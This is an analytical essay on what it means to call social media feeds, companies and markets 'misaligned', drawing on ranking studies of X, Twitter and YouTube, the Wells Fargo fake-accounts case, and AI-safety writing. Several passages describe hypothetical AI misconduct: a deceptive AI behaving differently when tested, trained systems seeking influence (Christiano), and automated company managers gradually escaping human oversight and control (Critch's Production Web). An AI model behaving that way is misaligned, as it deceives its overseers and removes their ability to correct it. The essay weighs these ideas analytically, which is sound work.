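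A product can seem cunning when the cunning belongs to the people who made it. Brette mentions Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to hide their emissions during pollution tests. The cars polluted less when inspectors were measuring than they did on the road, and people fear the same kind of behavior from a deceptive AI. Volkswagen's programming explains this without supposing that the engines wanted to pass. When a feed seems to dodge its critics, it is similarly worth looking for the people who changed it.

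Relying on a shared word is also risky. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the AI researcher Phil Agre, who wrote in the 1990s that AI's vague vocabulary makes its methods seem more widely applicable than they are. A designer who applies a method to a new case may make a wildly unreasonable assumption without noticing. For example, someone might apply the theorem about incomplete objectives to a feed because both the feed and the machine in the theorem are called "misaligned", and so assume that the feed optimizes without limit. Agre added that the vocabulary keeps designers from thinking of alternatives. People who treat a feed as an alignment problem tend to look for a better objective, and they may overlook simpler options such as showing posts in chronological order or ending the feed after thirty posts.

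### Which use came first?

The metaphor reading would be stronger if people had first called AI agents misaligned and then extended the word to feeds, but the history is mixed. Economists were already writing about the alignment of performance measures, a sense that involves no scheming machine, before "value alignment" became a label for a problem with AI.

Vendrov and Nixon took the word from AI safety when they applied it to feeds, even though economists had already used it for something closer to a feed.

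A word's origin is weak evidence of what it means now. "Deadline" once meant a line that people would die for crossing, as the encyclopedia's entry notes, but people who use the word today aren't speaking figuratively. A better test would be to collect articles about feeds from the past ten years that use "misaligned" and track what share also mention dangerous AI. If that share has fallen steadily, the word probably no longer depends on the image of dangerous AI.

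### Where the tests conflict

The two results that conflict most sharply are still compatible. "The loss function and the agent are both misaligned" sounds natural, as if both were misaligned in the same way, yet much of what people expect of a misaligned agent is false of a loss function or a simple feed. Similarly, foxes and oysters are animals in the same sense of the word, even though only foxes are cunning. Being an animal doesn't make a fox cunning, and having an objective that diverges from what its testers want isn't enough to make an AI deceive them. The AI also has to understand the testers and be able to plan.

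The word's history also conflicts with critics' paraphrases of it. Vendrov and Nixon borrowed it from people who study AI agents, but a critic who uses it today may be happy to replace it with "optimizes clicks, which diverge from what users are glad to have seen". The paraphrase is better evidence because it shows which claim the critic is willing to defend.

Most of the results fit the reading that "the feed is misaligned with its users" is a literal statement in the broad sense of "misaligned", which is objective mismatch, and that the agent sense is a narrower one inside it. The feed is misaligned in the broad sense if its measure diverges from the standard. The statement becomes metaphorical when someone adds hiding, plotting or resistance. This settles a question about English, but it can't show how different feeds and agents really are. Liu points out that "fruit" and "vegetable" mark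 an everyday distinction that doesn't map neatly onto any division in nature.

Philosophers have reason to be suspicious of claims that a word has separate senses. The encyclopedia's entry quotes Saul Kripke, who called it "the lazy man's approach in philosophy" to claim that a word is ambiguous whenever one's thesis is in trouble. Critics of feeds could abuse the two senses of "misaligned" in this way. Suppose a critic says that a feed is misaligned and will therefore outwit any regulator. An engineer replies that the feed only sorts posts, and the critic answers that she only meant a mismatch. Her answer defends the claim that the feed is misaligned, but to show that it will outwit the regulator, she still needs evidence about how its software plans or what the company will do.

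## Measuring the mismatch in social media feeds

A critic who claims only a mismatch can check the claim with data. She has to know what the feed favored and what her chosen standard would have favored, and she needs a baseline for comparison. Researchers usually use a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most of this work concerns X, which offers both a ranked "For You" feed and a "Following" feed.

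### Stated values and the posts X favors

Epstein and colleagues judged X's ranking by the values users said they held. They used a list of 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. They recruited 715 participants to match quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. In September and October 2024, the participants installed a browser extension that recorded both of their X feeds. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value. The researchers then estimated which values made X more likely to promote a post from an account the user followed.

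The table shows the average rank correlation between each user's own ordering of the 19 values and several other orderings. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Values expressed in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts the user follows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X's ranking favored | −0.23 | −0.04 |
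| Posts that users thought the ranking favored | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that fit their values moderately well, but X's ranking then works weakly against those values, though more than users realize. If two orderings of 19 values are unrelated, a value's position typically differs by 7.7 places between them. The typical difference is 6.5 places at a correlation of 0.30 and 8.3 places at −0.15, the average for the whole sample. So X's ranking matched users' values slightly worse than a ranking that ignored them would.

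The ranking favored posts that expressed obedience to rules, tradition and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone. The researchers seem to have used one set of these estimates for all users. If so, the negative correlation mostly means that X promotes values its American users tend to rank lower, and it would be little evidence of how well X tailors each person's feed.

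The study also measured the direction in which the ranking shifts the values expressed in a feed, but a feed shifted away from its reader's values can still suit her. Suppose a woman values caring most, and 60 of every 100 posts from accounts she follows express it. A ranking that cuts this to 50 works against her values, but half of those posts still express caring. The estimates cover only posts from followed accounts, although the For You feed also includes posts from other accounts.

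Epstein and colleagues repeated the study after preregistering their analysis plan. This time the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore fairly good for Democrats. For Republicans, the correlation changed sign between the two studies and was close to zero in both.

There is very little data to support the loop they proposed as an explanation, in which people reply to posts they object to and the ranking learns to show them more. They had 961 reactions from 149 people to posts with value labels. Replies made up 6.8% of reactions, so if that share applies to these 961, the last row of the table is based on about 65 replies.

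A few replies could still affect the ranking a great deal. Under weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. If 100 reactions consisted of seven replies and 93 likes, and each like added one point to the scores, the replies would add as many as 189 points and the likes 93. At the tenfold ratio of August 2026, the replies would add 70.

Young people in the qualitative study *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* similarly reported that when they reacted to a post out of curiosity, concern or disagreement, or to support somebody, the platform treated the reaction as interest and showed them more posts like it. They can't see the ranking formula, so their reports show only how the feed looks to users.

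The gap between the parties could also come from a ranking that favors posts popular across X, even if Democrats sent no angry replies. Epstein and colleagues measured popularity by the total likes, reposts and replies that posts received from everyone on the site. The values in popular posts matched participants' values less well than the values in posts they had liked or reposted themselves, and matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. X could test this explanation by setting the weight of replies to zero for a random half of its users and checking whether the mismatch shrank.

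According to *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI's news article about the study, the feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior. The researchers didn't compare better and worse versions of the algorithm, so the study provides no evidence for this claim.

### What users say they want to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about individual posts, a more direct way to learn what they want from a feed than a questionnaire about values. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed an extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The extension covered the page while it worked, so users didn't see the ranked tweets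 before the survey.

The researchers mixed the two sets in random order and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed, and what emotions they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the user felt about that side after reading it.

The second column of the table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. The third column converts this difference into the chance that a random tweet from the ranked feed scores higher than a random tweet from the chronological one, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the feeds were the same, the chance would be 50%.

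| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological | Chance that the ranked tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| User wants tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
| User wants tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 | 45% |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 | 63% |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 | 70% |
| Author is hostile to the other side | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 | 45% |

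Whether this feed was misaligned with its users depends on which tweets we count. People slightly preferred the company's ranking overall, but they wanted the political tweets it picked less than the ones they would have seen without it. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer, so in politics at least, people said they preferred the tweets from the feed they spent less time on.

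Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make users happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings by whether users come back. Users felt happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The researchers then simulated a feed that follows users' wishes by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. These were less angry and less partisan than the tweets in the ranked feed. But nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So a feed that fits its users' wishes better may be worse in the view of people who want citizens to hear from their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility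 fell a lot and the share of tweets from users' own side didn't rise.

The simulation could choose only among twenty tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so it shows little about what a platform could do with all its tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating twenty tweets in a survey is unlike scrolling through a feed. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 answer the questions about the tweets themselves, and the results were similar.

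### Re-ranking people's own feeds

Epstein and several of his colleagues also worked on *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, which describes a feed that follows users' values. The feed uses the same arithmetic as X's ranking, but with values in place of reactions. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's values, and the user has a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. A post that scores 6 on caring gains six points for a user whose weight on caring is 1 and loses six for a user whose weight is −1.

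The first experiment, in March 2025, had 141 participants. A questionnaire identified the values each of them held most strongly. In each of four rounds, participants saw two unlabeled versions of their own feed, one sorted by a single value and the other by X. They correctly picked out the version sorted by the value in 76% of rounds. The figure was 90% when the value was caring, but 47%, no better than guessing, when it was avoiding upsetting others.

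In July 2025, another 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognized their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one recognized it 62% of the time. A feed based on several of a person's values is harder for that person to check, which makes it harder to rely on users to notice when a platform gets their values wrong.

The researchers also compared the new order with X's order for 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders. The two orders agreed on about 53% of random pairs of posts, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion is too strong, because sorting by almost any two different criteria would produce about as much disagreement.

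The experiments tested whether people could recognize the feed they had asked for, which leaves open whether they would be happier with it after a month. X had already filtered all the posts, so a feed that applied users' values to every available post might look quite different.

### Turning the ranking on and off

Researchers have to assign feeds at random to find out how they affect people. In the best-known early attempt, academics working with Meta during the 2020 American election replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They published their results in 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but that their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

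This might mean that ranking has no political effect, or that it had its effect before the experiment and people's views didn't change back when it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues could test the second idea because some X users in 2023 had chosen the chronological feed, so the experiment could turn ranking on for them as well as off for others. The researchers paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed the study.

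| | Began on chronological feed and stayed | Began on chronological feed and switched | Began on ranked feed and stayed | Began on ranked feed and switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
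| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

In the first two columns, switching the ranking on raised every figure. Across all the questions about policy and current events, it moved people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. In the last two columns, switching it off made no significant difference. About three times as many people had begun on the ranked feed, so a small sample alone doesn't explain that result. The reported figures imply that switching off moved the overall index of views by between −0.03 and 0.06 standard deviations, so it didn't undo a shift of 0.12.

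The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry, since someone who turns the ranking off keeps the list of accounts that it helped to build. The ranked feed showed users more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations, whose share fell from 27% to 11%. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these people's chronological feeds would afterward have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

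Any comparison with a chronological feed is limited because that feed may already contain some of the ranking's influence. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study. An audit that finds a small gap between the ranked and chronological feeds may therefore underestimate how much the ranking has changed what a person sees.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, whiter and more educated than the rest, and they may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a desire for control. Adjusting for the known differences didn't change the result. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. Another platform might push people in a different direction or not at all, and so might X in another year, since its owner and ranking have changed over the years.

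The ranking had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on how much people disliked the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested a more targeted method, which did affect feelings toward the other party. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, a language model identified posts in the X feeds of 1,256 participants that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved these posts up or down. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings toward the other party became two points warmer among people who saw fewer of these posts and two points colder among people who saw more, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

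The shift was only two points out of a hundred, though according to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers compared it with the change that usually takes about three years in the United States. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether the shift lasted once the feeds went back to normal.

The two experiments are compatible. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes the amount of news, entertainment and hostility at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. The re-ranking experiment changed only the hostile posts, and it ran during a campaign, when there were probably more of them. So we have good evidence that hostile posts in a feed can make people dislike the other party more, but weaker evidence about how much of that dislike X's own ranking causes.

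### Evidence in favor of ranked feeds

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that people are worse off without ranking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* that Mosseri told an Australian press briefing on September 10, 2026, that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that users' satisfaction drops sharply. He said this happens because the feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Mosseri had a strong interest in making this argument, because Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off.

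Engagement plausibly falls when a feed's ranking is switched off. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 found that it did, and Twitter's own tests found that people spent more time with the ranked feed. The size of the fall varies a lot. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off the ranking on X reduced their measure of engagement by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. However, they relied on users' own reports.

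The claim about satisfaction would matter more to a critic who judges feeds by users' wishes, but outsiders can't check it without knowing whom Instagram asked, what it asked them and how long they had used the chronological feed. The closest independent result is from Milli and colleagues, who found that users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is in the same direction as Mosseri's claim, but it is much smaller than a sharp drop. Instagram is also a different product from Twitter, with fewer arguments and more photographs.

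Constantin objects that Mosseri's main figure, the 50%, is the result Australian legislators want, since they consider heavy use the harm. This is a fair reply to the figure but doesn't answer the claim about satisfaction. The article's better objection is that brands post so often partly because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and they won't stop as soon as a user turns the ranking off.

Users' habits may have a similar effect. A person can follow 800 accounts without trouble while a ranking hides most of the accounts' posts, but will feel swamped when the ranking is turned off. If that explains the drop in satisfaction, the drop should shrink as people unfollow the accounts they don't care about. Instagram could test this by tracking the same users for several months.

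Studies of YouTube also cast doubt on some common complaints about recommender systems. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe the evidence that recommenders cause polarization and radicalization as mixed. They cite recent audits that found no "rabbit holes" leading to extremist videos and only very mild narrowing of political views. The audits found that people chose the extreme videos themselves. They also cite an experiment in which automated accounts imitated users with extreme tastes, and YouTube steered them toward more moderate videos. Researchers still dispute whether YouTube's recommendations lean toward one political side.

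Their own test suggests that matching recommendations more closely to the viewer could make them worse by some standards. They took the real viewing histories of 97 Americans and asked three language models to reorder the videos YouTube had suggested. When told only to match the viewer's history, the models chose videos that were more relevant but covered a narrower range of political views. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for viewers who had watched such videos before.

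A longer instruction to add variety and demote such videos reduced the problem on all three models, and their lists were still more relevant than YouTube's. But nobody watched the videos on these lists, so the results are better evidence about the models' choices than about the effects on viewers. The model that flagged conspiratorial and extreme videos was also wrong about nearly four in ten of the videos it flagged.

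### Why the measures disagree

Epstein and colleagues found that X favors posts that conflict with users' values, while Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the posts the ranking selected. Both can be right, because a person's values in life can differ from what she wants to read. A nurse may value caring for others above everything else and still open X to read about football. In the slider experiment, the weights people chose for their feeds had a correlation of only 0.39 with their answers to the values questionnaire. Noise in both measures probably explains some of the difference, but people like the nurse must explain some of it too.

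Preference surveys, satisfaction ratings and wellbeing measures also cover different stretches of time. Suppose a man opens an app at bedtime, planning to stay for twenty minutes. On the chronological feed, he looks at 40 posts in twenty minutes, is glad to have seen 24 of them and puts the phone down. On the ranked feed, he looks at 100 posts in fifty minutes and is glad to have seen 70.

If a survey asks the user to rate each post, the ranked feed scores higher, 70% to 60%. If it asks about the whole session, his rating could go either way, depending on whether he thinks of the 70 good posts or the half hour he hadn't planned to spend. If it asks a month later how he has been sleeping, the chronological feed scores higher. Even if he answers every question honestly, a company could choose the question that suits it.

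Satisfaction ratings are also skewed when people who dislike a service leave it. If 80 of an app's 100 users rate it 4 out of 5 and the other 20 rate it 1, the average is 3.4. If those 20 then delete the app, the average rises to 4.0, although nobody's experience has improved. An operator can avoid this by continuing to survey people who leave, or by comparing randomly assigned groups and counting everyone who started in each.

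Wellbeing also depends on health, work, money and family, so the effect of a feed is hard to detect. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing, but their figures for people who switched the ranking on are consistent with anything from a gain of 0.04 standard deviations to a loss of 0.10. A loss of 0.10 would be modest for one person but serious across hundreds of millions of users. A study would need several times as many people to rule out a loss of that size.

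It makes sense to choose a measure that fits the claim. Someone who claims that a feed ignores what its users want should ask them about the posts they see, but a claim that the feed makes them miserable calls for a measure of misery. A good result on one measure is weak evidence against the other claim.

Operators have some data of the first kind. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies rank partly by predictions of users' survey answers, and that this can keep users for longer. So it seems that fitting a feed to people's wishes doesn't always reduce engagement, though these rankings still give engagement much more weight.

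### Mismatch and harm

Finding that a feed diverges from a standard does not by itself show that anyone is worse off, and a feed that gives people what they ask for can still leave them worse off. The table groups four of the results by the conclusions they support.

| Result | Evidence of a mismatch | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| X favors values that users put lower down | Yes, with users' stated values, mainly for Democrats | None, because the researchers didn't measure effects on users |
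| Users want the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones | Yes, with users' stated wishes | Slight, in a worse opinion of the other side just after reading |
| Switching X's ranking on moves views in a conservative direction | None, because the researchers didn't ask whether users wanted this | Disputed, because it depends on whether the new views are worse |
| Moving hostile posts up makes people colder toward the other party | None, because the researchers didn't compare the feed with a standard | Yes, if the coldness counts as harm, though it may not have outlasted the experiment |

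Conservatives may welcome the shift in the third result, while liberals may consider it a harm. People of any party could object that the ranking changed users' opinions without their knowledge, but that objection depends on a separate standard, such as a right not to have a company change one's politics. A chronological feed would not be neutral by this standard either, because it gives the most space to the users who post most often.

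Comparing a feed with each user's wishes would miss some harms. In the essay *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026), the psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues that platforms amplify a small number of extreme voices and so mislead people about what most others believe. A feed could mislead people this way while showing each user exactly the posts she enjoys.

A skewed feed isn't necessarily a mismatch either. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports systematic partisan imbalances in the political videos TikTok recommended. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the feed should match each user's politics, the balance of available videos or the balance of opinion in the country. The paper also includes a survey of 1,008 users about the skew, but people's impressions can be wrong, as they were about X's ranking.

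Randomized experiments provide the best evidence of harm, but they can miss harm that comes from changes in what other people post. Each experiment changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people, or in Meta's case a small share of its users, while everyone else kept posting as before. If ranking harms people by leading them to write angrier posts, participants on a chronological feed would still see those posts, and the experiment would show no difference. To test for this kind of harm, researchers would have to change the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen towns or countries, then compare what people there wrote and how they felt with the rest.

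## Companies and markets called misaligned

People who call companies or markets misaligned rely on case histories and arguments, because nobody can experiment on a company's whole business model or a market the way a platform can test a ranking by changing it for randomly chosen users. One of the best-documented cases is Wells Fargo, an American bank whose sales quotas led employees to open millions of accounts and other products that customers hadn't authorized. In 2020 the bank accepted the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* as true, so we have to guess less than usual about what people inside the company knew.

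### The sales quotas at Wells Fargo

From 1998, Wells Fargo focused increasingly on cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers. It told investors that its approach started from what customers needed. As evidence of success, it published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of accounts and other products per household. Some executives' pay depended partly on how fast this number grew.

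The metric was a poor guide even before anyone cheated. Suppose a branch serves 100 households with six products each. If it attracts ten new households that open one account each, the average falls to about 5.5. If it instead talks 20 existing customers into savings accounts they will never use, the average rises to 6.2.

The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set sales goals that rose nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, people across the division thought the goals were far too high to meet by selling things customers wanted. Managers kept judging employees by the goals, and many believed they could lose their jobs if they fell short. Some employees forged signatures to open accounts. Others moved customers' money into unauthorized accounts so that the accounts would count as sales, or changed customers' phone numbers so that they wouldn't find out. Employees also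 persuaded people to accept accounts they didn't need.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, fined the bank in September 2016. According to the CFPB (2016), the bank's own analysis found more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers might not have authorized.

The cheating also raised later goals, because leaders based them on earlier sales and rarely subtracted the fake ones. Suppose a branch can honestly sell 1,000 products a year, and its goal is always 10% above the previous year's total. To meet the goal, it has to fake 100 sales in the first year, 210 in the second and 611 in the fifth. If leaders counted only honest sales, the branch would fall 100 short every year. A feed that is retrained on the reactions its own ranking provoked has a similar feedback loop.

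### Was it the quota, the staff, the managers or the bank?

Leaders of the Community Bank told the board that dishonest individuals were to blame. The employees did act against customers' interests, and the bank dismissed more than 5,300 of them between 2011 and 2016. But if a few bad recruits had caused the problem, dismissing them should have helped. The cheating had begun by 2002, when a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado, lost their jobs over it, and it lasted until 2016, when the division abolished its product sales goals. The OCC's *Notice of Charges* also blames the business model, though it contains allegations by lawyers for the bank's main regulator, not findings.

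The quota was misaligned with customers' needs, the standard the bank itself had announced. In 2012 a senior staff member suggested that the division stop paying for accounts that nobody funded, debit cards that nobody used and more than one checking account per customer per day, but the head of the division was unwilling to change the sales model fundamentally. The badly chosen measure therefore explains how the trouble started better than why it lasted 14 years.

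The managers had been warned. An internal investigator called the problem a "growing plague" in 2004, and by 2012 some regional executives were regularly objecting to the goals. That year, a risk officer asked a colleague why the head of the division was putting together a plan they knew nobody could meet. The colleague answered that the head was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". Her division later calculated a version of the metric that counted only products in use, and recognized that up to ten percent of the accounts in the published version had been idle for a year. It never released the new version, partly because she and others feared that investors would ask about past sales. The managers had misaligned incentives in the economists' sense, because their pay and reputation depended on a number that no longer measured what shareholders cared about.

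It is fair to call Wells Fargo as a whole misaligned with its customers, but the usual explanation, that it put profit ahead of people, fits only partly, because the fees it collected were small compared with the penalties. According to the CFPB's order, employees may have opened and funded 1,534,280 deposit accounts without permission. About 85,000 of them incurred fees, totaling about $2 million, or about $24 each. The bank paid $185 million in penalties in 2016. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Its shares lost about $7.8 billion in value after the scandal broke.

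The fake accounts were more useful for raising the metric, which helped convince investors that the bank was growing. In 2013 the metric rose by 0.11. Of this, 0.04 came from counting an existing product that the bank had previously left out, and the rest came from accounts that nobody had used for at least a year. Wells Fargo told investors that cross-selling had reached a record. Shareholders who sold before 2016 may have benefited, but those who kept their shares did not.

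### Measurable goals and intended ones

Wells Fargo is a small example of a process that Christiano expects to spread. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argues that some goals are easy to pursue by trial and error because anyone can quickly see whether an attempt worked. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that persuade him. She can't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants this way, because she has no quick way to score her attempts. Similarly, reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime.

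Christiano thinks institutions already favor goals they can measure, and that machine learning will strengthen this preference by letting people search far more strategies. A company can profit by serving customers well, but with enough searching it will also find ways to profit by manipulating them or gaining influence over regulators. He imagines investors who try to do good with their profits and end up surrounded by advisers who merely convince them that they have succeeded.

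Christiano expects people to keep correcting faulty measures for a while, but they need information from other sources to do it. Wells Fargo's customer satisfaction surveys could have revealed the problem, but some employees entered false contact details so that the surveys wouldn't reach the people they had cheated.

The essay also describes a different danger, that training might produce systems that seek influence and perform well only because good performance brings them influence. Christiano mentions growth-obsessed companies as an existing example of something that tries to expand its influence. This danger requires something close to an agent, whereas a measurable goal can crowd out an intended one in any optimization process. Someone who uses the essay to criticize companies should therefore say which argument they mean.

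*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that the argument about measurable goals depends on a much larger gap for machine learning than for people and the institutions they build. If that is right, ordinary companies are weak evidence for Christiano's forecast. The bank's history shows that a measured goal can displace an intended one for years, but not that the displacement will grow. Better evidence would come from comparing companies that have automated their sales with similar companies that haven't, to see whether the automated ones increase sales without a matching rise in how useful customers find the products a year later.

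### People, ability and prices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doubts that companies are much like the AI systems he worries about. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained topics in AI alignment, he argues that a company is better than one person only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. A company also can't think faster than its employees, and it often chooses worse strategies than its smartest employee would.

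Companies also consist of people who care about things other than profit. An executive may give up profit because he is afraid of prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the employees who took the greatest legal risk would not receive most of the benefit, so they would have little reason to do it. Yudkowsky writes that tobacco companies have done terrible things, but that the people in them would still balk at a plan that killed everyone, including themselves.

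These are good reasons not to treat a company as a superintelligence, and they also limit what anyone can conclude from the theorem about incomplete objectives, which concerns an optimizer that never stops. They are weaker reasons to think a company will serve its customers. Many people at Wells Fargo objected to the quotas, but the goals still rose. Those who balked slowed the process, but others feared for their jobs, and nobody had to choose between the quota and survival.

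Yudkowsky adds that companies operate among governments, rivals and trading partners of similar ability. The Federal Reserve eventually restrained Wells Fargo by limiting the bank's growth in 2018. Its *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) announced the end of that limit. According to RegReport's *Fed drops 2018 Wells Fargo enforcement order* (2026), the agency ended the rest of its order in March 2026. But the first dismissals in Fort Collins came 14 years before the scandal became public, so correction can be slow even when the company is no more capable than its regulators.

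Economists would add that a company often serves its customers because it wants their money. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of self-interest. A bakery doesn't need to be given the goal of feeding people well if customers can taste the bread and go to another bakery across the street. On this view, profit is a fairly good proxy for value to others as long as prices are right.

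Prices are right if they include the costs a sale imposes on everyone. Suppose a factory spends $8 to make a lamp, sells it for $10 to a customer who values it at $11, and causes $5 of damage to its neighbors' health. The factory gains $2 and the customer $1, but the neighbors lose $5, so everyone together is $2 worse off. If the factory had to pay for the damage, each lamp would cost it $13 and it would stop making them. The right price would align profit with society's interests, however greedy the managers were.

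The defense also assumes that customers agree to buy, and at Wells Fargo many didn't. An account opened with a forged signature doesn't give even the limited evidence of what a customer wants that buying a loaf does. Roughly 94% of the suspect deposit accounts incurred no fees, so most of these customers had no charge that might have alerted them. Free feeds are an intermediate case, since users choose to open the app but may stay longer than they meant to.

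### If a company is an agent

So far the case against the bank relies only on people, a measure and some rules. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that some organizations are agents in their own right. They hold that an agent forms beliefs and aims and acts on them, and that a group with suitable procedures can do this.

Part of their argument concerns voting. Suppose three directors agree that a bank should launch a card only if it is both legal and profitable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is legal but unprofitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but illegal. Most of them think the card is legal and most think it is profitable, but only one would launch it. To be consistent, the board has to overrule most of its members on at least one of these three questions, so its view is not just the majority view on each.

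If List and Pettit are right that groups can be agents, a company can be misaligned in the narrow sense as well as the broad one. Whether the company itself is an agent matters less than it would for a feed, because its managers are agents who can hide things and resist correction. People may therefore reasonably expect a misaligned company to do both even if List and Pettit are wrong. During its 2015 examinations of Wells Fargo, for example, the bank's primary regulator received information that understated the sales pressure, which can be explained without treating the bank as an agent.

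The theory matters more when someone asks what the company knew. Wells Fargo's *Board Report* says the directors learned of about 5,300 dismissals only through the settlements of September 2016. The board had an interest in giving that account, but if it is true, the board formed the company's official view without knowing about dismissals that were common knowledge in one division. A critic who thinks of the bank as one scheming agent will miss that part of the problem was its failure to act as a single agent.

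A market isn't an agent on this account, because it has no procedure for its members to settle on a belief or an aim. It is still an optimization process, since companies that earn more tend to grow and those that lose money tend to close. It can therefore be misaligned only in the broad sense.

### Harm that doesn't depend on who causes it

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made a case for worrying about such processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still ends up in the same place.

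Critch's main example is the Production Web, a story about a future in which companies buy software that does the work of managers, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another. They keep customers happy with cheap goods while people gradually lose the ability to understand or stop them, and eventually they use up resources that humans need to live. In a second version, the software replaces engineers first and managers later. In a third, the banks automate themselves to keep up. All three versions end the same way, which Critch attributes to the competitive pressure they share.

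The philosopher Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that a role, such as producer in a market, can explain more about the outcome than the firm that fills it. Critch himself doesn't treat the process as an agent, because he thinks that would confuse more than it would help. He concludes that making each AI system serve its owner may not be enough and that people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

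Christiano replied under the post that the story is dangerous only to the extent that the individual systems in it are misaligned. He said the automated companies know they could do far better for their shareholders and don't, and he asked why a loyal automated manager wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. Critch answered that the board would already have told the manager to consult it less often, because companies that kept consulting their boards were losing to faster rivals. Each board would regret this and wish the others would stop.

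Two invented cases show what they disagree about. In both, a company and its only rival can each do something that pays off at the other's expense. The table gives the company's profit.

| The company and its rival can | Neither does it | Only the company does | Only the rival does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop reviewing their automated managers' decisions | 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Dump waste in a river they both use | 10 | 11 | 8 | 9 |

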